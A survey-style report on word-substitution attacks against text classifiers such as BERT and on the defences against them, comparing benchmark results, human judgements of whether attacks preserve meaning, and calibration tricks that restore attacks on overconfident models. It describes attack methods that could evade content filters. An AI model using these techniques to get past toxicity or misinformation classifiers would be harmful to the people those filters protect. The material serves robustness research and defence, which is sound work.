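|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 (×1.8) | 62.5 (×1.8) | 55.8 (×3.9) |
| Offline, one random version | 83.5 (×1.9) | 50.3 (×1.5) | 52.2 (×2.1) |
| Offline, eight random versions | 83.3 (×5.4) | 60.9 (×8.0) | 61.3 (×9.3) |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5 (×3.0) | 49.0 (×56) | 61.5 (×8.6) |
| Offline, best-first search | 84.6 (×5.4) | 54.3 (×60) | 62.3 (×63) |
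| Online, random | 84.9 (×15) | 68.5 (×249) | 66.0 (×280) |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 (×3.9) | 67.4 (×58) | 65.3 (×28) |
| Online, best-first search | 85.3 (×21) | 78.9 (×271) | 68.7 (×216) |

The rough estimate at the start of this section fits these measurements fairly well. It predicts that 1,000 queries per review would slow training by a factor of 335. Online random sampling, which always uses 1,000 queries per review, slowed IMDB training by a factor of 249.

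Generating attacks online improved robust accuracy most on IMDB. With best-first search, it raised robust accuracy by 24.6 points over offline augmentation but took 4.5 times as long. With TextFooler, it added 18.4 points in almost the same training time. Online best-first search added 6.4 points on BoolQ and 0.7 on SST-2. None of the methods lowered clean accuracy by more than a point.

Training on eight random versions of each IMDB review gave more robustness than training on one version found by best-first search, and took less than a seventh of the time. On BoolQ, random sampling came within a point of best-first search and saved a similar amount of time. Part of this advantage comes from having more examples. With one altered version per IMDB review, best-first search reached 54.3% and random sampling 50.3%, so the search added only four points.

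The training also protected against a different search method. Under a genetic attack, the IMDB classifier trained online with best-first search was 81.9% accurate, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary classifier. But this attack used the same list of permitted replacements, so the test doesn't show whether the protection extends to other synonyms.

### When a stronger attack repays its cost

FreeLB did better on IMDB than every offline method, and only training with one random version was faster. Ivgi and Berant describe it as dramatically outperformed by search-based attacks, which is true on IMDB only of the online ones. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning takes 30 minutes. Going by the IMDB slowdowns, FreeLB takes 54 minutes and reaches 62.5%, online TextFooler takes 29 hours and reaches 67.4%, and online best-first search takes five and a half days and reaches 78.9%. (A slowdown of 1.8 is surprisingly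 low for the four perturbation steps used on IMDB. The 3.9 measured on BoolQ is closer to what four steps should cost, and would make it about two hours.)

How much a stronger attack helps depends largely on how many altered texts the attacker can choose from. Under Ivgi and Berant's rules, an SST-2 sentence has about 28 permitted versions on average, so a few random samples cover much of the set. Using one random version per sentence gains 3.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the method that uses the most computation. An IMDB review has around $10^{64}$ versions, and the most compute-intensive method beats using eight random versions by 18 points. BoolQ passages have around $10^{25}$, and the difference is 7.4 points. Because training took so long, Ivgi and Berant ran the online methods only once on IMDB and BoolQ, so differences of a point or two between them may be chance.

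For short texts, a few random replacements are probably enough. For long ones, a slow search makes sense if robustness to synonyms justifies days of training, but a developer should first try a faster attack inside the training loop. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on examples that each took a fraction of a second to generate, and it was still 88.0% accurate under a genetic attack more than a thousand times slower. This approach also adds computation only during training. The finished classifier runs at its usual speed, whereas a defence such as SAFER has to classify many versions of every text it receives.

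## Does embedding-space training stop word-substitution attacks? Comparisons, 2021–2025

By 2021, researchers had published many defences against word-substitution attacks, but their papers gave no reliable way to tell which worked best. Li and colleagues listed several reasons. Attacks differed in where they got replacement words, how many words they could change and how often they could query the model. Most papers tested a defence against only a few attacks, even though a model that withstands one attack can fail against another. Many defences also trained on the attacker's own synonym list, although a real defender cannot control which list an attacker uses.

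### The same rules for every attacker

Li and colleagues' benchmark applies the limits on attackers described at the start of this report. They set the maximum share of changed words and the maximum number of candidates per word by testing an undefended BERT. Beyond 50 candidates per word, for instance, its accuracy hardly fell further. The query limit suits greedy attacks, which replace each word at most once. Genetic and particle swarm searches did badly under it, so Li and colleagues left them out.

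The three attacks are TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them. Each was tested on 1,000 texts from the test set. Defences that need a synonym list received one built from ordinary GloVe vectors, while the attackers' list came from vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, which contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words.

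The table gives accuracies in per cent for BERT. The TF, TB and BA columns show robust accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. MixADA trains on blends of examples as well as on attacked texts, InfoBERT adds two penalties from information theory, and RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the predictions.

| Defence | AG News: clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB: clean | TF | TB | BA |
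|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Offline augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
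| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Hull (Zhou and colleagues) | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Hull (Dong and colleagues) | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

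FreeLB never trains on replaced words, yet on IMDB it protected better than offline augmentation under all three attacks. FreeLB++, a variant that Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, did best under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets and slightly improved clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, it leads SAFER by only 1.4 points, which could be chance with 1,000 texts, although Li and colleagues write that it beats every other defence on IMDB by a large margin. On AG News, six other defences, including the original FreeLB, did better against BERT-Attack.

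Defences built on synonym lists lost much of their advantage when the attacker used a different list. Giving them the attacker's list raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for Zhou and colleagues' hull method, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for Dong and colleagues' hull method. All three still fell short of FreeLB++, which uses no list and reached 51.5%.

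SAFER's score also depends on how it combines its predictions. The benchmark averages the model's raw outputs over the random copies of a text. When SAFER counts votes instead, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rises from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to voting making the attacker's search harder. Replacing one word may lower the model's confidence without changing any votes, so the attacker cannot tell that the replacement helped.

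### FreeLB++: a larger ball and a longer search

FreeLB++ omits FreeLB's projection back into the ball and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Since each step has length $\alpha$, the perturbation after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha$$

The number of steps therefore also determines how far the perturbation can go. In the two-number example used for FreeLB, the perturbation of "beautiful" could not be longer than 0.10. Without that limit, seven steps take the input to (0.568, −0.046), which is closer to "pretty" than to "beautiful". A 30-step search also needs 30 forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning.

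Li and colleagues varied the radius on AG News. The results are again accuracies in per cent.

| Radius | PGD: clean | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

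Enlarging FreeLB's perturbation radius from 0.01 to 1 raised its accuracy under TextFooler by 15.3 points but did not help against BERT-Attack. A radius of 1 gives the same results as no limit because FreeLB's steps never take the perturbation that far.

They then varied the number of steps with the limit removed. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while robust accuracy peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Robust accuracy fell beyond those points, perhaps because the perturbed embeddings no longer resembled the original text. Each extra step made the search more thorough and the ball larger, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of the two changes. Testing 3, 10 and 30 steps inside a ball of fixed size would separate them.

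### A study that ranks embedding perturbations last

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about robustness. They compared three ways of training BERT to classify film reviews:

- Augmentation before training. SSMBA masks some words and lets a language model fill them in, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Neither tries to fool the classifier.
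- Text attacks during training, using A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-Attack.
- Embedding perturbations during training. One version uses PGD to raise the loss. The other, called LDS, penalizes changes in the model's prediction, as virtual adversarial training does.

The table gives their results for models trained on IMDB. The average is over four attacks: TextFooler, A2T, BAE and particle swarm optimization. Accuracy on Yelp reviews measures how well the model generalizes to a different kind of review.

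| Training | TextFooler's success rate | Average success rate | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, Yelp | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 63.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 81.3% | 61.0% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 45.9% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 211 |
| A2T | 86.5% | 59.5% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 1,601 |
| A2T-MLM | 65.3% | 49.2% | 92.7% | 89.2% | 1,494 |
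| BERT-Attack | 72.8% | 52.6% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 1,495 |
| LDS | 91.5% | 71.4% | 93.2% | 92.1% | 163 |
| PGD | 94.7% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 158 |

PGD gave the best clean accuracy on IMDB but made the model easier to attack with TextFooler. TextFooler's success rate of 94.7% implies a robust accuracy of about 5%, compared with 18% after ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on text attacks is necessary for robustness, whereas embedding perturbations are best for generalization. Their results for back-translation weaken the first claim, since attacks on the model trained with it had the lowest average success rate on IMDB, and it took about an eighth as long as A2T.

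The results on generalization are more consistent. Models trained on short film-review snippets were 87.1% accurate on Yelp after ordinary training and 88.2% after PGD, but only 80.4% to 83.6% after training on text attacks. Like Yoo and Qi, Altinisik and colleagues suspect that the drop came from replacements that changed a review's meaning. LDS also did badly, with 81.8%.

### Why the rankings differ

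PGD on embeddings slightly raised clean accuracy in both studies, but its effect against TextFooler on IMDB differed. It raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 26.0% in the benchmark and lowered it in the study by Altinisik and colleagues. That study didn't test FreeLB++, and the benchmark didn't test text attacks generated during training, so neither study shows which of these two methods gives more protection.

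A difference in models probably does not explain the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues say they used "BERT-small", but their ordinary model was more accurate on IMDB than the benchmark's.

The small radius explains part of the result. They took three PGD steps and limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003. Even at 0.01, the benchmark's PGD model was only 2.7 points better than an undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler. At 0.1, it was 24.5 points better. Results at 0.003 are therefore little evidence of what a larger radius could do.

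The limits on the attacker matter too. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked the same models with and without limits. They used the benchmark's limits, and for SST-2, which the benchmark does not include, they allowed changes to 20% of the words. All the adversarial methods took ten steps. The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last row is their own method, which also perturbs the model's weights.

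| Training | SST-2: no limits | SST-2: limits | AG News: no limits | AG News: limits | IMDB: no limits | IMDB: limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 26.9 |
| PGD | 10.9 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 10.3 | 40.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 13.3 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 47.6 | 15.8 | 48.2 |
| Mixed perturbation | 31.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 36.0 | 58.4 |

With limits on the attacker, FreeLB++ gained 21.3 points on IMDB over ordinary training. Without limits, it gained 7.3 and PGD gained only 1.8. Training with embedding perturbations seems to force attackers to make more changes to succeed, which helps most when they are tightly limited. Altinisik and colleagues describe no comparable limits in their tests.

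Neither the radius nor the limits explain why PGD made their model worse than an undefended one. Their IMDB results for TextFooler also look unusual for A2T training, which raised the attack's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5%. Yoo and Qi, who designed A2T, measured a fall from 85.0% to 66.0%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from details of the training or attacks on that dataset.

### Perturbing the weights as well

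The method of Xu and colleagues starts from the fact that a defender cannot list every text an attacker might write, but does control the model's parameters. They look for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. In each of ten rounds per batch, the algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\,\|w_k\|\,\frac{\nabla_w L(w_k,\,x+\delta_k,\,y)}{\|\nabla_w L(w_k,\,x+\delta_k,\,y)\|}$$

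With $\eta$ at 0.00001, each move is a hundred-thousandth of the weights' length. The algorithm then computes the loss with both the weights and the embeddings perturbed, adds the parameter gradient to a running total, and takes the next step on the embeddings. After the last round, it restores the original weights and updates them with the accumulated gradient. It also subtracts a running total of the weight perturbations, including those from earlier batches, so the weights move away from directions that have repeatedly raised the loss. Each round requires two backward passes instead of FreeLB++'s one.

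The method greatly improved robustness on SST-2 and IMDB but barely changed it on AG News. Its accuracy on AG News under the limited TextFooler was 50.7%, slightly below the 51.6% from combining FreeLB with a weight perturbation borrowed from image classification. An unlimited BERT-Attack still reduced the model's accuracy on IMDB to 15.9%.

### Turning the gradient back into words

Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, use embedding gradients to choose real replacement words. Their method, GenerAT, builds on DeBERTa-v3, which consists of two networks with shared embeddings. During pre-training, a generator fills in masked words, and a discriminator learns to tell which words the generator has replaced. GenerAT trains the discriminator as a classifier in the following steps:

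1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the embeddings.
2. Mask some of the words, perturb the shared embeddings along that gradient, and let the generator fill in the gaps. The perturbation influences its choice of words, but the result is an ordinary text.
3. Train the classifier on the original text, penalize differences between its predictions for the original and altered texts, and train it to identify the replaced words.

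The loss adds these parts together:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{PTD}}L_{\mathrm{PTD}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{SKL}}L_{\mathrm{SKL}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{PTD}}$ is the error in identifying replaced words, and $L_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is the same symmetrized divergence that SMART uses. If the generator turns "wildly uneven movie" into "strangely uneven movie", the model should keep its prediction and recognize "strangely" as a replacement. Detecting replacements provides a training signal for every word instead of one label for the whole text.

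GenerAT averaged 80.1% on five tasks from the AdvGLUE development set, compared with 40.7% for FreeLB. That comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit, because the FreeLB figure comes from a standard BERT, while ordinary fine-tuning of the model used for GenerAT already scored 66.9%. Adding only the generated attacks and the consistency penalty raised this to 71.1%, and adding only the detection task raised it to 73.7%. The full method improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same model by 13.2 points. But AdvGLUE is a fixed set of examples, and Zhao and Mao did not search for new attacks against the finished model. They also did not check that the generated words preserve the text's meaning.

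### One gradient step, repeated over more passes

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, returned to pure embedding perturbations and tried to reduce the computation they require. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the perturbation from a single gradient step had the same sign as the perturbation from several steps in over 90% of coordinates. Between successive passes through the data, a text's perturbation kept the same sign in 77% to 97% of coordinates.

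Their method, FAT, therefore takes one step and starts it from what it learned in the previous pass. If $\delta'$ is the text's previous perturbation, $n$ its number of words and $d$ the number of coordinates per word, then

$$\delta^0 = \frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta^0 + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_{\delta^0}L}{\|\nabla_{\delta^0}L\|_2}$$

$U$ draws a random size for each coordinate, and the sign of the old perturbation gives its direction. FAT needs two backward passes per text, while five-step PGD needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much computation as ten of PGD.

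An extended version, *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025), reports these robust accuracies (in per cent) for BERT under TextFooler. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD, 10 passes | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
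| FAT, 10 passes | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| FAT, 30 passes | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

Most of the gain comes from training for longer. After ten passes, FAT is no better than PGD on AG News. After 30 passes on IMDB, PGD does slightly worse than the full FAT method and slightly better than FAT without its special starting point, but PGD takes about three times as long. Clean accuracy settles after a few passes, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy will stop before the model has gained most of its robustness.

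FAT's lead over other methods depends partly on where the comparison figures come from. For BERT on IMDB, Yang and colleagues copied the competing results from another paper, and FAT beat the best of them by 30.3 points. When they trained RoBERTa themselves, FAT beat TAVAT by 7.6 points (74.4% to 66.8%). Their undefended BERT was also more accurate under TextFooler than the benchmark's (24.5% compared with 10.3%), so FAT's 70.8% is not directly comparable with FreeLB++'s 45.3%.

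FAT also beat a defence that trains on synonyms. With RoBERTa on IMDB, FAT was 74.4% accurate under TextFooler and 55.1% under BERT-Attack, while the hull method of Dong and colleagues scored 51.9% and 48.1%. With about five hours of training instead of ten, FAT scored 30.9% under TextFooler and the hull method 2.3%. In this comparison, the hull method used the synonyms from its original paper, not the candidates these attacks use. The comparison by Li and colleagues, in which FreeLB++ also came out ahead, is still the better test of a defence that has access to the attacker's list.

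FAT also helps against an attacker with access to the model's gradients. Under the relaxation attack of Guo and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 0.4% with ordinary training to 46.8% with FAT. FAT helps little against rephrased sentences. It raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 8.8% under MAYA, an attack that rewrites sentences as well as replacing words.

### Covering the synonyms or smoothing the model

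One explanation for these results is that a large enough ball around a text's embeddings contains the embeddings of the altered text, so the model has already trained against the attack. This would make FreeLB++ a rough version of the hull methods. In Li and colleagues' radius experiment, robustness to TextFooler rose as the ball grew, which fits this explanation.

It is doubtful that embedding-space training stops word-substitution attacks, because a substitution can move a word's embedding further than the training does. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 paper on another defence, defines a word's synonyms as its neighbours in separately trained GloVe vectors, and words that are close there need not be close in BERT's own embeddings. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes a word substitution as a large shift that differs for each pair of words, and calls the usual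 training perturbation of 0.5 small in comparison. FAT's perturbation for a whole review has a length of at most 0.25, which moves each word by about 0.015 when spread evenly over an average 268-word review.

FreeLB++ has the same problem, although its ball is larger. In the radius experiment on AG News, where an attacker may replace 13 words, the perturbation of a whole text had a length below 1. If each replacement moves a word by 0.5, the combined shift is $0.5\sqrt{13}$, or about 1.8. The ball could contain texts with a few replacements of that size, but not a text with all 13.

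The other explanation is that the training makes the model less sensitive to changes in general, including changes much larger than those it trained on. Several results support this. Xu and colleagues plotted the loss around SST-2 examples and found that it became flatter as FreeLB++ took more steps. They also compared original texts with altered versions that had nearly changed the prediction. The distance between the two versions was about the same in most models at the embedding layer, but in later layers it was smaller in the more robust models. So the network had learned to reduce the effect of the replacement words, even though the training had not brought them closer to the originals.

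Flooding-X, a 2022 method outside adversarial training, only prevents the training loss from reaching zero and doesn't perturb the embeddings. Yet in the figures that Yang and colleagues cite, it gave BERT 40.5% robust accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 26.3% for PGD. Adding weight perturbations to FreeLB++ also improved robustness on IMDB by 10.2 points with the same number of embedding steps, so a larger ball is unlikely to explain the improvement.

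Smoothing very close to the original text does not seem to be enough. LDS explicitly penalizes changes in the prediction within a radius of 0.003, and it had the highest average attack success rate on IMDB in Altinisik and colleagues' study. Smoothing too far from the text also does harm. FAT's robust accuracy peaked at a radius of 0.2 and fell substantially as the radius approached 1. The evidence favours smoothing across a moderately large region as the main explanation, but most of it is indirect.

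A direct test would measure how far each attacked text lies from the original in the model's embeddings. If the protection comes from coverage, it should drop sharply once that distance exceeds the training radius, whereas if it comes from smoothing, it should decline gradually. Researchers could also train with perturbations of the same length but without the components that point towards synonyms. This should eliminate most of the protection if coverage explains it.

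Misspellings that change the number of word pieces would be another test, because the altered text has a different number of embeddings and so cannot lie in the ball. TextBugger makes some edits of this kind, and FAT raised BERT's accuracy against it on IMDB from 48.7% to 75.0%. But TextBugger also replaces whole words, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from resisting misspellings.

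## Was the measured robustness real? Reassessments, 2020–2024

Robust accuracy counts every changed prediction as an error, which is valid only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. It also overstates robustness if the attack misses some of the model's errors. From 2020 onwards, several studies found both problems in published results on text classifiers.

### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

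In 2019, Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label a person would give it. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning with crowd workers. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and asked ten workers per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier surveys had often asked only how similar the original and altered texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words.

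They then tightened TextFooler's limits until the workers agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. The vectors of a word and its replacement now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5. The original and altered texts needed a similarity of at least 0.98, and the changes could not add any errors that a grammar checker detected. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%.

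A better search recovered little of the lost attack success. On the film-review snippets, a genetic search under the tightened limits succeeded on 12.0% of texts, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, but used over 160 times as many queries. Some of the remaining successes are clearly model errors. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT label the review positive.

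Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argued that even fewer attacks are valid. Their crowd workers rated single replacements, shown with a few words of context, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. An attack usually replaces several words, so they estimated the share of attacks in which every replacement is valid:

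$$p(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\,v^{\,i}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that replace $i$ words, and $v$ is the probability that a single replacement is valid. With $v$ at 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it replaces one word, 6% if it replaces two, and 1.4% if it replaces three. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. These estimates treat the replacements as independent, and no one rated the complete texts, though Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimates too high.

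They also found that TextFooler compares the text after each word replacement with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes can take the text far from the original without failing the check. Comparing every version with the original, at the same threshold, lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 and the minimum text similarity to 0.9 lowered it further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

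### A changed meaning can leave the label intact

For a sentiment classifier, the altered text only has to keep its sentiment. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd, but a reader might still take it as praise. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 adults original and attacked reviews of up to 50 words and asked whether each was positive or negative. Participants saw each text without its other version. The table gives the share of answers that matched the dataset's label.

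| Texts | Matching labels |
|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks tested | 71.9% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of attacked texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The result for TextFooler was not significantly worse than for the originals, so the 4% estimate is weak evidence of how often this attack changes the sentiment. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, and participants labelled the resulting texts little better than by guessing. In both studies, attacks of this kind were the least trustworthy.

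The number of replaced words did not affect how often participants gave the correct label. Capping the share of changed words, as most comparisons of defences do, therefore doesn't ensure that a text keeps its correct label. The cap may make the texts look more natural, because participants were more suspicious of texts with more changes. Overall, they thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the originals.

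The problem also appears in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which describes a competition entry. Human judges found that only 7% of the team's altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa. Perhaps an attacker has to change the meaning to fool such a model, but the judges saw too few attacks on other models to test this.

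Some researchers now check labels as part of their experiments. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators checked 690 claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of cases. Overall, these fifteen preserved it in 90.2% of cases. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o instead of people to judge the meaning and fluency of attacked texts. The model labelled 91.5% of the original film-review snippets correctly.

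### What a classifier learns from a wrong label

If an attack reverses a text's true label, adversarial training trains the classifier to make a mistake. One of TextFooler's attacks changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new text negative. Adversarial training would add it to the training data with the label "positive".

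Robust accuracy rewards the same mistake, since a classifier counts as robust if it ignores the difference between "powerful" and "pompous" and as fooled if it notices. This may happen often, because attacks tend to introduce words that are evidence for another label. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues found that 67% of the words TextFooler removed occurred at a higher rate in the article's correct topic than in any other, compared with 25% of the replacements. The replacements were also rarer, with a median of 18 occurrences in the training data against 736 for the removed words, so some errors may occur simply because the classifier rarely saw the new words.

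Morris and colleagues had found that offline training on TextFooler's examples did not make BERT more robust. They also tried 825 examples from the tightened attack, which did not significantly improve robustness either. These examples slightly raised accuracy on clean film-review snippets, whereas the original attack's examples had slightly lowered it. *TaeBench* (2024) reports that toxicity detectors did become more resistant to unseen attacks after training on examples that had passed a quality filter.

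Clean accuracy may not reveal this kind of damage, since an ordinary test set contains few pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A better test would use small edits that reverse the label, such as changing "powerful" to "pompous". A classifier that had learned to ignore such edits would fail this test even if its robust accuracy were high.

### Attackers who don't need natural text

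Unnatural text can still be a real threat. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should test attacks on security tasks and start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts abuse needs to get past a filter and still insult the target, and awkward wording may not matter. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) presents an attack with this aim, which succeeds only if the classifier labels a toxic text as benign. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated PDF, know that someone has altered it, and don't mind as long as they can still understand it.

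A phishing email or an invented news story has to convince its reader as well as evade a filter, so Dyrmishi and colleagues don't regard unnatural versions as a relevant threat. They accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's purpose. Even the abusive post must still be abusive after the change. This reply can therefore defend an attack that produces clumsy text, but only if the text keeps the meaning the attacker wanted to convey.

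Synonym replacement also may not be the attack to prepare for. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym replacement and whole-sentence paraphrasing implausible methods for spammers, and tests simpler spelling changes instead.

### Extreme confidence can hide the way to an attack

Even when every altered text keeps its label, an attack can fail because the model's scores don't guide its search. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this happens when a classifier assigns nearly 100% confidence to almost all its answers. A classifier is miscalibrated when it is more or less confident than its accuracy justifies, for example when it gives answers 80% confidence but is not right 80% of the time.

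A classifier first produces a raw score, or logit, $l_c$ for every label $c$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x;\,T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the highest probability towards 1, and raising it makes the labels almost equally probable. Neither changes which label is most probable, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

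In the earlier TextFooler example, a classifier gave "a beautiful and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table shows how a temperature of 0.01 changes the probabilities for that sentence and three altered versions. The gap is the positive logit minus the negative one.

| Text | Gap | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beautiful and moving film | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1 |
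| a beautiful and moving movie | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| a gorgeous and moving film | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.999999998 |
| a gorgeous and touching film | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.000000002 |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker can see that "gorgeous" helps a lot and "movie" hardly at all. At 0.01, the first three probabilities all equal 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the probability or flips the label, so it would reject "gorgeous" and never reach the last text, which still fools the classifier.

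Raina and colleagues found the same effect on real models. They ranked the words of film-review snippets by importance, as TextFooler does, once with a normal classifier and once with an overconfident copy that made identical predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29.

They restore the attack by dividing the overconfident model's logits by a new temperature before searching. An attacker can choose the temperature that best fits the probabilities to a set of labelled, unaltered texts. In the example, dividing the enlarged logits by 100 brings back the probabilities 0.95, 0.94 and 0.55. Any text that fools the rescaled copy also fools the original, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the labels.

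This simple calibration was not enough for an underconfident model, so Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage. The search takes many similar queries, which a company offering the model online might notice and block.

### Which trained models lost their gain

The table gives DeBERTa's robust accuracy (in per cent) on the film-review snippets before and after calibration. "Normalized" means training rescaled the gradient for the model's parameters to a fixed length before each update.

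| Training | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | PWWS: before | PWWS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
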